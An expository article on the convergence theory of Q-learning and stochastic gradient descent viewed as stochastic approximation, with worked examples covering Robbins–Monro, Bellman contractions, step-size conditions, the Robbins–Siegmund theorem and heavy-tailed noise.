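# Convergence of Q-learning and stochastic gradient descent as stochastic approximation

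## Finding a fixed point from noisy samples

Stochastic approximation is the study of iterative methods for solving an equation when every evaluation of it carries random error. Stochastic gradient descent and Q-learning, two of the most widely used algorithms in machine learning, are both methods of this kind. Stochastic gradient descent minimises a function by following noisy estimates of its slope, and nearly all neural network training uses some version of it. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, uses a record of past actions and their results to estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring. The convergence proofs for the two algorithms share a recursion and much of the same probability theory, but they rely on different properties of the underlying equation. This difference determines how much of each proof still holds when a neural network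 replaces a table of numbers.

Stochastic approximation began with a problem in experimental statistics. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experiment whose average response M(x) rises with the level x of some input, such as a dose. The experimenter wants the level θ at which the average response equals a chosen constant c, but does not know M and can only observe one random response y in each trial. After every trial, their rule updates the level by x ← x + α(c − y), where α is a small positive number. To find the dose to which half of all subjects respond, the experimenter scores a response as 1 and a non-response as 0, and sets c = 1/2. The dose then drops by α/2 after each response and rises by α/2 after each non-response. Robbins and Monro proved that the expected squared distance between x and θ tends to zero if α shrinks over time at a suitable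 rate.

### Contractions and the noisy recursion

A fixed point of a map F̄ is a point x⋆ with F̄(x⋆) = x⋆. Root-finding problems are easy to rewrite as fixed-point problems. For example, the level θ above is the fixed point of F̄(x) = x + c − M(x). Whether a fixed point exists, and whether applying F̄ repeatedly will find it, depends on how F̄ changes the distances between points.

Distance needs a norm, a rule that assigns a length ‖x‖ to every vector. The Euclidean norm ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The max norm ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute entry. A map is a contraction in a given norm if there is a factor κ below 1 such that

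‖F̄(x) − F̄(x′)‖ ≤ κ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

Banach's fixed-point theorem of 1922 guarantees that such a map has exactly one fixed point and that the iteration xₖ₊₁ = F̄(xₖ) converges to it from any starting point at a geometric rate, with ‖xₖ − x⋆‖ ≤ κᵏ‖x₀ − x⋆‖. The fixed point is unique because two fixed points at distance d would satisfy d ≤ κd, so d = 0. Whether a map is a contraction depends on the norm. The Bellman operator defined below, for example, contracts in one norm and expands in another.

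Often nobody can evaluate F̄ itself, because it sums over an enormous data set or involves unknown probabilities. What is available is F(x, Y), a random evaluation that depends on a sample Y and whose average over Y is F̄(x). Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, survey the theory of the resulting recursion:

x ← x + α(F(x, Y) − x).

The step size α, also called the learning rate in machine learning, is the weight given to the new sample. With α = 1 and no noise, the recursion is Banach's iteration. With noise, α = 1 would discard everything learned earlier, while a smaller α averages over many samples. If F(x, Y) = Y and the step size at step k is 1/(k + 1), counting from zero, the recursion computes the running average of the samples.

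The update is the sum of α(F̄(x) − x), the move that an exact evaluation would have produced, and α(F(x, Y) − F̄(x)), which is noise. Chen and Maguluri's basic theorem assumes that F̄ contracts in some norm, that the samples are independent draws from one distribution, and that F(x, y) changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in x. Under the last condition, the noise can grow at most linearly with the size of x.

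### Noise and convergence

Noise is a martingale difference when its average is zero given everything that has happened so far. The past may affect how large the next error is likely to be, but not its average. Independent sampling guarantees this property, and so do some weaker conditions.

Markovian noise arises when the samples come from one trajectory of a random process, so that each depends on the one before. F̄ is then the average over the process's long-run distribution, and a sample may be biased towards the trajectory's current state. The bias fades if the process's distribution approaches its long-run form wherever the process started. This happens geometrically fast for a finite chain that can reach every state from every other and does not cycle with a fixed period. Chen and Maguluri show that the number of steps needed to come within α of the long-run distribution grows only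 like log(1/α), and for a small fixed step size their error bound under Markovian noise is worse by roughly that factor.

Convergence also has more than one meaning. The iterates converge almost surely if the sequence xₖ tends to x⋆ with probability 1. They converge in mean square if the mean-square error E‖xₖ − x⋆‖² tends to zero. Neither implies the other. Suppose the error at step k equals 1 with probability 1/k, independently of other steps, and is otherwise zero. The mean-square error is 1/k, which tends to zero, but with probability 1 the error equals 1 infinitely often. Conversely, if the error equals k with probability 1/k² and is otherwise zero, it is almost surely zero from some step on, but its mean square stays at 1. Almost-sure results describe the limit of a single run, while mean-square bounds can quantify the squared error after a given number of samples, averaged over runs.

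### Decision processes and the Bellman optimality operator

Reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning, usually models problems as Markov decision processes. Such a process has a set of states and a set of actions. Taking action a in state s yields a reward r(s, a) and leads to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), regardless of earlier states and actions. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

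A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The action value of a pair (s, a) under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking a in s and following the policy from then on. The optimal action value Q⋆(s, a) is the largest that any policy can achieve, and choosing an action with the largest Q⋆ in every state is an optimal policy. The behaviour policy, which collects the data, may choose actions at random while the algorithm estimates Q⋆.

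The optimal values solve a fixed-point equation. Let Q be any table with one entry for each state and action. The Bellman optimality operator H turns it into a new table:

(HQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′, b),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over actions b. Each entry becomes the immediate reward plus the discounted value, on average, of the best action in the next state. Q⋆ is the table that H leaves unchanged.

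H is a contraction in the max norm with factor γ. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, write out the calculation for the simpler operator that belongs to one fixed policy, and the maximum requires only one extra fact: the maxima of two lists differ by no more than the largest difference between matching entries. To see this, let b be the best action according to Q. Then max Q − max Q′ ≤ Q(s′, b) − Q′(s′, b), because max Q′ is at least Q′(s′, b). Swapping the roles of Q and Q′ gives the other direction. The proof then runs as follows. The rewards cancel, so for every pair (s, a)

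|(HQ)(s, a) − (HQ′)(s, a)| ≤ γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) |max_b Q(s′, b) − max_b Q′(s′, b)|

≤ γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ‖Q − Q′‖∞ = γ‖Q − Q′‖∞.

The final equality holds because the probabilities sum to 1. The bound holds for every entry, so it holds for the largest one. By Banach's theorem, Q⋆ is the only fixed point of H. Anyone who knows the rewards and transition probabilities can compute it by applying H repeatedly, which is called value iteration.

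### A three-entry example

A process with two states, A and B, is small enough to solve by hand. State A has two actions. "Wait" gives a reward of 1 and stays in A. "Try" gives no reward and moves to B or stays in A with equal probability. State B has a single action, which gives a reward of 2 and stays in B. The discount factor is 0.9.

The value of B is 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + …, which sums to 20. If "try" is the better action in A, its value v satisfies v = 0.9(½ × 20 + ½v), so v = 9/0.55 ≈ 16.36. "Wait" is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 16.36 ≈ 15.73. This is less than 16.36, so the assumption holds. Starting from a table of zeros, exact applications of H give:

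| Updates | A, wait | A, try | B | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.35 | 3.8 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 2.57 | 5.42 | 14.58 |
| 4 | 3.44 | 3.66 | 6.88 | 13.12 |
| Limit | 15.73 | 16.36 | 20 | 0 |

Each update multiplies the largest error by exactly 0.9, because the entry for B attains the bound, and 51 updates bring it below 0.1. From the fourth update onwards, "try" has the larger value in A, so the table gives the right action while its values are still wrong by as much as 13. The convergence theorems concern the values, so they do not show that the actions become right earlier.

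In the same example, whether an update moves closer to Q⋆ depends on the norm. If we raise the entries for "try" and for B in the optimal table by 1, applying H gives values that exceed the optimal ones by 0.9 in all three entries. The distance to Q⋆ shrinks from 1 to 0.9 in the max norm but grows from 1.41 to 1.56 in the Euclidean norm. So in a proof that tracks Euclidean distance, even exact, noiseless updates can move away from the solution.

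These updates also do not follow the gradient of an objective function. Near the optimum, a small increase in the entry for "try" raises the updated value of "wait" by 0.9 times as much, but a small increase in the entry for "wait" does not change the updated value of "try". If the updates followed the gradient of a smooth function, these two effects would be equal.

### Both algorithms in the common form

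Stochastic gradient descent fits the recursion after a small rearrangement. To minimise J(x) from noisy gradients, the algorithm updates x ← x + β(−∇J(x) + w), where β is its learning rate and w is noise with mean zero. Chen and Maguluri pick a constant η > 0 and set

F(x, w) = x − η∇J(x) + ηw, with α = β/η.

The update is then x ← x + α(F(x, w) − x). The average operator F̄(x) = x − η∇J(x) is one step of gradient descent, and its fixed points are the points where the gradient vanishes. If the curvature of J lies everywhere between σ > 0 and L (J is then σ-strongly convex and L-smooth), F̄ changes Euclidean distances by a factor of at most max(|1 − ησ|, |1 − ηL|), which is below 1 whenever η < 2/L. With σ = 1, L = 10 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.9, the same as for H in the example, but in a different norm. The constant η is used only in the analysis and does not change the algorithm.

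Q-learning replaces the average in H with a single observed transition. After taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, it updates one entry of the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r(s, a) + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)).

The target, r(s, a) + γ max_b Q(s′, b), contains the table's current estimates, which is called bootstrapping. To put the rule in the common form, let Y be the triple (s, a, s′) and let F(Q, Y) be the table Q with entry (s, a) replaced by the target.

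Q-learning stores action values, even though a table with one value per state would be smaller, because they can be estimated without bias from single samples. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, point out that with action values the optimisation over actions is inside the average over next states. (They minimise costs, whereas the example maximises rewards.) One sampled next state therefore gives an unbiased estimate. With state values the maximum is outside the average, so the estimate from one sample is biased. In the example, suppose the values are already optimal and one sampled outcome of "try" is compared with "wait", which is worth 15.73. The outcome is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 or 0.9 × 16.36 ≈ 14.73, so the maximum is 18 or 15.73. The average of these is 16.86, which overstates the true value of A by half a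 unit.

How many entries change at each step is a separate choice. Synchronous updating changes all of them, drawing a fresh next state for each state and action. This requires a generative model, which Belomestny and colleagues define as a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a sampled next state. Asynchronous updating changes only the entry just visited, as happens when the data come from a behaviour policy acting in the world. In the example, a trajectory that reaches B never leaves, so asynchronous updating stops changing both entries for A. Learning the full table from trajectories therefore requires restarts in A.

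When every pair does recur, the average operator for asynchronous Q-learning maps an entry that receives a fraction d of the updates to d(HQ) + (1 − d)Q. H contracts by a factor of γ and leaving an entry unchanged gives no contraction, so the average operator contracts in the max norm with factor 1 − d(1 − γ), where d is now the smallest fraction for any pair. If each step picks one of the three entries at random, d is 1/3 and the factor is about 0.967, compared with 0.9 for H. If "try" received only 1% of the updates, the factor would be 0.999. Rarely visited pairs slow convergence of the whole table, because other entries may depend on them.

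We can also describe the noise in the asynchronous algorithm in two ways. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, gives each entry its own step size, which is zero whenever that entry is not updated. The choice of entry may depend on past experience, as long as it is made before the next state is drawn. Given that history, the sampled target for the chosen entry is correct on average, so the noise is a martingale difference even along a single trajectory. Chen and Maguluri use one step size for the whole table, so the choice of entry becomes part of the sample Y, and the noise is Markovian when the data come from a trajectory. Both describe the same algorithm, but Tsitsiklis's description does not require long-run visiting frequencies, whereas the blended operator, and the explicit convergence rate derived from it, depends on them.

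### What a fixed step size leaves behind

Unlike in some problems, the noise here persists at the solution. With the table at its optimum, the target for "try" is still either 18 or 14.73. These average to the optimal entry, 16.36, but neither equals it, so every update from the optimum moves the entry away by 1.64α. If α stays fixed, the entry keeps moving forever.

Suppose B's entry has settled at 20, and let e be the error in the entry for "try". As long as "try" remains the better action in A, an update that lands in B turns e into (1 − α)e + 1.64α, and an update that stays in A turns it into (1 − 0.1α)e − 1.64α. The two outcomes are equally likely. Requiring the average of e² to be the same before and after an update gives a mean-square error of about 2.4α for small α. A step size of 0.01 leaves a typical error of 0.16, and a quarter of that step size leaves half the error. Chen and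 Maguluri's general bound for a fixed step size also includes a term proportional to α. It limits the mean-square error to at most the sum of that term and one that shrinks geometrically as the effect of the starting point fades. A larger α makes the second term shrink faster but increases the first.

Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning*, describe that floor more exactly for asynchronous Q-learning on trajectory data. They prove that, for a small enough fixed step size α, the table keeps fluctuating but its probability distribution converges geometrically fast to a limiting distribution. If every state has a single best action, the mean of that limiting distribution differs from Q⋆ by αb plus terms of order α², up to logarithmic factors, where b is a vector that does not depend on α. In the calculation above, the average of e was zero because each next state was drawn independently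 of the current error. Along a trajectory, the table and the next sample both depend on recent history, and their correlation can shift the average. Averaging the tables over time removes the fluctuations but leaves this offset. Doubling the averaged table for step size α and subtracting the averaged table for step size 2α can remove most of the offset, because the αb terms cancel.

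## 1951 to 1978: stochastic approximation and stochastic gradient descent

The first convergence theorem for the noisy recursion concerned a single unknown number, the level θ at which an average response M(x) equals c. Robbins and Monro let the step size change from trial to trial, so that the level moves by

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + αₖ(c − yₖ),

where yₖ is the random response at level xₖ. They assumed that every response lies between −C and C for some constant C, that M never decreases, and that M has a positive slope at θ. The experimenter fixes the positive step sizes in advance, and they satisfy

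Σ αₖ = ∞ and Σ αₖ² < ∞.

Steps of 1/k meet both conditions. The theorem then gives E(xₖ − θ)² → 0 from any starting level. (The 1951 paper has Σ αₖ/(α₁ + … + αₖ₋₁) = ∞ in place of the first condition. A classical result of Abel and Dini makes the two equivalent.)

The proof follows the mean-square error eₖ = E(xₖ − θ)² from one trial to the next. Expanding the square gives

eₖ₊₁ = eₖ − 2αₖDₖ + αₖ²Nₖ,

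where Dₖ = E[(xₖ − θ)(M(xₖ) − c)] is the average pull towards θ and Nₖ = E(yₖ − c)² is the average squared correction. M(x) − c has the same sign as x − θ, so Dₖ is never negative, and Nₖ is at most (C + |c|)² because the responses are bounded. The squared steps have a finite sum, so the noise terms add only a finite amount to the error over the whole run. Since the error cannot fall below zero, Σ αₖDₖ is finite as well, and eₖ approaches some limit.

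To show that the limit of eₖ is zero, Robbins and Monro bounded the pull toward θ from below. After k trials the level is at most Aₖ from θ, where Aₖ is its starting distance plus (C + |c|) times the sum of the steps so far. For large k, |M(x) − c| ≥ (K/Aₖ)|x − θ| in that range, for some constant K > 0, so Dₖ ≥ Keₖ/Aₖ. If eₖ stayed above a positive number, Σ αₖDₖ would be infinite, because Σ αₖ/Aₖ is infinite. But the previous step showed that Σ αₖDₖ is finite, so eₖ tends to zero.

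Robbins and Monro suspected that assuming bounded responses was unnecessarily strong and proposed bounding the variance instead, but they did not know whether their theorems would still hold. They also proved convergence only in mean square. Julius Blum proved almost-sure convergence in 1954.

### What each step-size condition prevents

Setting c = 0 and M = ∇J turns the Robbins–Monro rule into stochastic gradient descent on an objective J. Its learning rate β differs from α only by the constant factor η from the previous section, so the two conditions also apply to β. The objective J = ½x² shows what goes wrong without them. Its gradient is x, so the update is xₖ₊₁ = (1 − βₖ)xₖ + βₖwₖ, where wₖ is the noise.

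If the step sizes have a finite sum, the iterates can converge to a point short of the solution. For example, with step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on and no noise, successive updates multiply the iterate by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16, …, and the infinite product of these factors is 1/2. A run that starts at 10 therefore approaches 5 instead of the solution at 0.

Step sizes that sum to infinity guarantee convergence, but not in any reasonable time. On J = ½ · 0.01x², steps of 1/k shrink the starting error roughly in proportion to k^(−0.01), so halving it takes about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, steps. Steps of 100/k would shrink it in proportion to 1/k after about the first hundred steps. The theorem does not distinguish between the two schedules, and a user who does not know the curvature cannot tell which one is adequate.

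The second condition controls the noise. Suppose wₖ equals +1/βₖ or −1/βₖ, each with probability βₖ²/2, and is otherwise zero, independently at each step. Then wₖ has mean 0 and variance 1, and each non-zero shock moves the iterate by exactly 1. If Σ βₖ² is infinite, then with probability 1 infinitely many shocks occur, by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, and the sequence does not converge. If the sum is finite, then with probability 1 only finitely many shocks occur.

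So almost-sure convergence can fail without the second condition if the noise is only known to have bounded variance. On this objective, steps that tend to zero and have an infinite sum, such as 1/√k, are enough for mean-square convergence. Almost-sure convergence can also hold without the second condition when the noise is better behaved. With Gaussian noise of constant variance, steps of k^(−z) give almost-sure convergence on J = ½x² for every z between 0 and 1, even though the squared steps have an infinite sum when z ≤ ½.

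Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz (1952) extended the method to finding the maximum of a function observed only through noisy values. They estimated the slope from two observations, one on each side of the current point. The gap between the observations has to shrink, but more slowly than the steps, because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise. Steps of 1/k with a gap of k^(−1/3) at iteration k are suitable.

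Aryeh Dvoretzky (1956) proved a theorem that covers both schemes. In it, each new iterate is a function Tₖ of the past iterates plus a zero-mean error, and the error variances have a finite sum. If |Tₖ − θ| ≤ max(ρₖ, (1 + aₖ)|xₖ − θ| − gₖ), where ρₖ tends to zero, Σ aₖ is finite and Σ gₖ is infinite, then xₖ converges to θ in mean square and almost surely.

### The Robbins–Siegmund theorem

Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund isolated the probabilistic part of such arguments in 1971. Their theorem is about a sequence of non-negative random numbers V₀, V₁, …, which in applications is a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the solution. Neri and Powell (2024), in *A quantitative Robbins-Siegmund theorem*, state it in the following form. Suppose that aₖ, bₖ and dₖ are also non-negative, that the past up to step k determines all four quantities, and that

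E[Vₖ₊₁ | past] ≤ (1 + aₖ)Vₖ − dₖ + bₖ,

with Σ aₖ and Σ bₖ finite almost surely. Then, almost surely, Vₖ converges to a finite limit and Σ dₖ is finite.

Here dₖ is the expected decrease, bₖ is what the noise adds, and aₖ allows for errors that grow with V itself. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) gives a full proof. The proof first removes the growth term by dividing Vₖ by the product of the factors (1 + aᵢ) so far; this product stays finite. It then subtracts the accumulated noise terms and adds back the accumulated decreases. The result is a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value, given the past, never exceeds its current value.

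Joseph Doob had shown that a supermartingale with a fixed lower bound converges almost surely. If it kept crossing between two levels, a gambler could buy at the lower level, sell at the upper one and make an unlimited expected profit from a game that is never favourable. The process here may lack a fixed lower bound, because the sum of the subtracted noise terms, though finite, may be very large. Weissmann therefore stops the process as soon as that sum exceeds a chosen level, applies Doob's theorem, and lets the level grow.

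The theorem gives no convergence rate. It includes Doob's theorem as a special case, and Neri and Powell point out that supermartingales can converge arbitrarily slowly. They instead bound how long one must wait for a period in which the process is unlikely to vary much. Suppose a non-negative supermartingale has a starting mean below K, where K > 1. Then for any sequence of non-overlapping time windows fixed in advance, however long, roughly the first 200(K/(λε))² windows include at least one in which the process has probability below λ of varying by ε or more. This is weaker than a rate because the process can still move after that window.

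### Stochastic gradient descent on a strongly convex objective

With the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, the convergence proof for stochastic gradient descent takes only a few lines. Suppose J is σ-strongly convex and L-smooth, so that its curvature lies between σ > 0 and L, and let x⋆ be its minimum. The update is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − βₖ∇J(xₖ) + βₖwₖ.

Given the past, the noise has mean zero and expected squared length at most B(1 + ‖xₖ − x⋆‖²) for some constant B. All norms in this proof are Euclidean, and ⟨u, v⟩ denotes the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries.

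Take Vₖ = ‖xₖ − x⋆‖². Subtracting x⋆ from both sides of the update and squaring gives

Vₖ₊₁ = Vₖ − 2βₖ⟨∇J(xₖ), xₖ − x⋆⟩ + βₖ²‖∇J(xₖ)‖² + 2βₖ⟨wₖ, xₖ − x⋆ − βₖ∇J(xₖ)⟩ + βₖ²‖wₖ‖².

Now average over the new noise, holding the past fixed, and bound the terms in turn:

- Strong convexity gives ⟨∇J(xₖ), xₖ − x⋆⟩ ≥ σVₖ, so the second term is at most −2σβₖVₖ.
- The gradient is zero at x⋆ and changes by at most L times the distance, so ‖∇J(xₖ)‖² ≤ L²Vₖ.
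- The fourth term averages to zero, because the past fixes everything in it except wₖ, whose mean is zero.
- The last term averages to at most Bβₖ²(1 + Vₖ).

Together these give

E[Vₖ₊₁ | past] ≤ (1 + (L² + B)βₖ²)Vₖ − 2σβₖVₖ + Bβₖ².

This is the Robbins–Siegmund inequality with aₖ = (L² + B)βₖ², dₖ = 2σβₖVₖ and bₖ = Bβₖ². Because Σ βₖ² is finite, so are Σ aₖ and Σ bₖ. The theorem then implies that Vₖ converges almost surely to some finite limit V∞ and that Σ βₖVₖ is finite. If V∞ were positive, Vₖ would eventually stay above V∞/2, and Σ βₖVₖ would be infinite because Σ βₖ is. So V∞ = 0, and xₖ converges to x⋆ almost surely.

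The proof uses each step-size condition once. The finite sum of squares controls the noise, and the infinite sum rules out a positive limit. The argument resembles the one from 1951, but it takes averages given the past instead of over all runs, which makes the convergence almost sure instead of mean-square. Weissmann proves the same result using the objective gap J(xₖ) − J(x⋆) as the Lyapunov function.

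### When a gradient step is a contraction

The proof above needs small steps even without noise. For J = ½(x₁² + 4x₂²), σ = 1 and L = 4. A noiseless step of 0.4 shrinks the squared distance to 0.36 times its previous value, but the bound gives only Vₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 0.8 + 2.56)Vₖ = 2.76Vₖ, which allows it to grow. The bound is loose because it combines the weakest curvature in one term with the strongest in another, although no single direction has both.

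A sharper calculation works directly with the map F̄(x) = x − η∇J(x) from the previous section. If J is twice differentiable, then for any two points x and y

F̄(x) − F̄(y) = (I − ηA)(x − y),

where I is the identity matrix and A is the average, along the segment from y to x, of the matrix of second derivatives of J. That matrix is symmetric, and its eigenvalues, the curvatures in its principal directions, lie between σ and L. The eigenvalues of I − ηA therefore lie between 1 − ηL and 1 − ησ. A symmetric matrix stretches Euclidean length by at most its largest absolute eigenvalue, which gives the contraction factor stated there,

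max(|1 − ησ|, |1 − ηL|).

This is below 1 exactly when 0 < η < 2/L. The best choice is η = 2/(σ + L), which makes the two terms equal and gives the factor (L − σ)/(L + σ).

In the example the best η is 0.4. The step maps (x₁, x₂) to (0.6x₁, −0.6x₂), so every distance shrinks by exactly 0.6. From (1, 1) the iterates are (0.6, −0.6), (0.36, 0.36) and (0.216, −0.216), while J falls from 2.5 to 0.9, 0.324 and 0.117. The second coordinate overshoots the minimum each time, but by less and less. Other values of η give:

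| η | Multiplier of x₁ | Multiplier of x₂ | Contraction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 (none) |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.4 | 1.4 (expands) |

Small steps make slow progress along the flat direction, and large steps diverge along the steep one, so the ratio L/σ limits the speed of plain gradient descent. With the best step size, each step multiplies the error by at most 0.6 when L/σ = 4, but by as much as 0.98 when L/σ = 100.

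The Euclidean norm suits gradient steps because second-derivative matrices are symmetric, but other norms may not work. For example, if the curvatures are 1 and 19 along perpendicular directions turned 22.5 degrees from the coordinate axes, a step with η = 0.1 multiplies Euclidean distance by 0.9 but can multiply max-norm distance by 1.27. The Bellman optimality operator contracts max-norm distance but can stretch Euclidean distance, as in the three-entry example.

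### Objectives that are not convex

The training loss of a neural network is generally not convex, and its gradient step need not contract in any norm. The function J = cos x is a simple nonconvex example. It has a minimum at every odd multiple of π, and each minimum is a fixed point of the gradient step, whereas a contraction has only one fixed point. Near x = 0, where J has a maximum, a step of size η multiplies small distances by about 1 + η.

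Convergence proofs for such objectives use J itself as the Lyapunov function. They assume that J has a finite lower bound J⋆ and that it is L-smooth, which here means that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance between two points. Smoothness implies the descent lemma,

J(y) ≤ J(x) + ⟨∇J(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

Putting in one noisy gradient step and averaging over the noise gives

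E[J(xₖ₊₁) | past] ≤ J(xₖ) − βₖ(1 − Lβₖ/2)‖∇J(xₖ)‖² + (L/2)βₖ²E[‖wₖ‖² | past].

Weissmann assumes that the noise variance is at most B(1 + J(xₖ) − J⋆). With Vₖ = J(xₖ) − J⋆, the inequality again has the Robbins–Siegmund form once the steps are below 2/L. The theorem then implies that, almost surely, J(xₖ) converges to a finite value and Σ βₖ‖∇J(xₖ)‖² is finite. Since Σ βₖ is infinite, the gradient norm comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often.

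The gradient norm cannot keep returning to any fixed size ε > 0, because x would have to move at least ε/(2L) each time the norm grew from below ε/2 to above ε. After the first step of such an excursion, the gradient norm is at least ε/2, so the gradient steps move x by at most (2/ε)Σ βₖ‖∇J(xₖ)‖² over the excursion, plus the length of the first step, which tends to zero. The sum over the whole run is finite, so late excursions contribute almost nothing to it. The accumulated noise Σ βₖwₖ also converges almost surely, because the variances of its terms have a finite sum along almost every run. Late excursions are therefore too short to reach ε, and the gradients tend to zero.

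The theorem does not establish whether the iterates approach a point, or which one. The gradient can be zero at a poor local minimum or at a saddle point, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others. The iterates can also diverge. For example, when gradient descent on J = 1/(1 + x²) starts from x = 1, x grows without bound while the gradient and the objective both tend to zero.

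In exchange, this setting does allow a simple rate. If the noise variance is at most B and every step is at most 1/L, Weissmann shows that the smallest expected squared gradient norm in the first K steps is at most

(2(E[J(x₀)] − J⋆) + LB Σ βₖ²) / Σ βₖ,

up to the exact place where the sums end. Steps proportional to 1/√k make this shrink like log(K)/√K, even though their squares have an infinite sum. The bound concerns the best iterate of a run, and finding that iterate would require exact gradients, which the algorithm does not compute.

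### What the noise may do

The proofs assume two conditions on the noise. The first is that its mean given the past is zero. Drawing each training example uniformly at random, independently of earlier draws, satisfies this condition because the expected gradient of the loss on a random example is the gradient of the whole loss. Going through a shuffled data set without replacement violates it, since the examples already used change the average of those that remain.

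The second condition allows the variance to grow, but no faster than the squared distance from the solution. Robbins and Monro's assumption of bounded responses excludes such growth, as does a constant bound on the variance, but it occurs even in simple problems. Suppose the data consist of two examples with losses ½x² and (3/2)x². The average loss is x², with gradient 2x, but the gradient of a randomly chosen example is x or 3x. The noise is therefore −x or +x, and its variance is x².

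Noise that grows with |x| lowers the largest usable step size. With exact gradients, the update in this example multiplies x by 1 − 2β and converges for every β below 1. With random examples, it multiplies x by 1 − β or 1 − 3β, and the average of x² changes by a factor of 1 − 4β + 5β² per step, which is below 1 only for β < 0.8. At β = 0.9 the multipliers are 0.1 and −1.7, and the mean square grows by 45% per step. Almost every run still converges to zero, because the two multipliers occur about equally often in a long run and one step of each multiplies x by −0.17. The mean square grows because of a few runs with long streaks of the −1.7 multiplier.

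Weissmann describes a still weaker condition, now common, that allows the variance to be as large as a constant plus multiples of the objective gap and the squared gradient norm. For smooth, strongly convex objectives, this is equivalent to allowing the variance to grow with the squared distance from the solution. For other objectives, the condition can hold when there is no single solution from which to measure distance.

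### Constant steps

In the two-example problem, the noise vanishes at the solution, so SGD with a constant step such as 0.4 converges to it. The noise vanishes in this way whenever one parameter setting minimises the loss on every example. If no such setting exists, noise remains at the solution and a constant step leaves an error floor, as in the Q-learning example. For a small fixed β, the inequality from the strongly convex proof implies that the mean squared error at this floor is at most about Bβ/(2σ). For J = ½x² with noise of variance 1, the exact value is β/(2 − β), which is about 0.053 for β = 0.1 and 0.005 for β = 0.01.

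Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation*, describe the whole distribution of the error, not just its mean square. Under a contraction condition that strongly convex, smooth objectives satisfy, the distribution of the iterates approaches a unique limit geometrically fast. Iterates drawn from this limit are typically at a distance of order √β from x⋆. If the noise has a finite third moment and further regularity conditions hold, they prove that the limiting error, divided by √β, differs from a Gaussian by at most order √β log(1/β), measured by how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

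Both the √β scale and the Gaussian shape depend on curvature at the minimum. For J = ¼x⁴, the curvature there is zero, so the pull back towards the minimum is much weaker and the spread is of order β^(1/4). Wang and colleagues identify the non-Gaussian limit for general convex objectives, but their error bound for these objectives relies on hypotheses that they support with numerical experiments and do not prove.

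### Noise with infinite variance

Every argument so far uses the variance of the noise. Gradient noise measured in deep learning and reinforcement learning often has heavy tails, meaning that very large values are much more common than under a Gaussian. Theorists model this by assuming only that E‖w‖ᵖ is finite for some p between 1 and 2, so the variance may be infinite.

In this case, a typical iterate of stochastic gradient descent may be close to the solution even when the expected objective is infinite. *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan, 2025) describes a standard example that suggests the method fails, then argues against that conclusion. In the example, the method starts at the minimum of J = ½x² and takes one step. The iterate is then β times the noise, so its expected square and the expected objective are both infinite. These infinite values come from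 rare, very large errors.

Fatkhullin and colleagues therefore use ‖x − x⋆‖ᵖ as the Lyapunov function in place of the squared distance. For a convex J whose noisy gradients satisfy E‖∇J(x) − w‖ᵖ ≤ Gᵖ, they prove

E[‖xₖ₊₁ − x⋆‖ᵖ | past] ≤ ‖xₖ − x⋆‖ᵖ − pβₖ(J(xₖ) − J⋆)/‖xₖ − x⋆‖²⁻ᵖ + 2²⁻ᵖβₖᵖGᵖ.

This has the Robbins–Siegmund form, with Σ βₖᵖ < ∞ in place of Σ βₖ² < ∞, and steps of 1/k satisfy this condition for every p > 1. If J is also strongly convex, the decrease is at least a constant times βₖ‖xₖ − x⋆‖ᵖ, and the earlier argument gives almost-sure convergence. The gradients of a strongly convex J grow without bound far from its minimum, so the assumption on G requires the iterates to stay in a bounded region. The algorithm can ensure this by projecting each iterate back into the region.

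SGD converges more slowly when p is smaller. For strongly convex objectives, Fatkhullin and colleagues show that the typical error, the p-th root of E‖x − x⋆‖ᵖ, falls like T^(−(p−1)/p) after T samples. Reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many samples at p = 2 and 1,000 times as many at p = 1.5. No method that uses only noisy gradients can improve on this rate in general. The step sizes, 2/(σk), do not depend on p.

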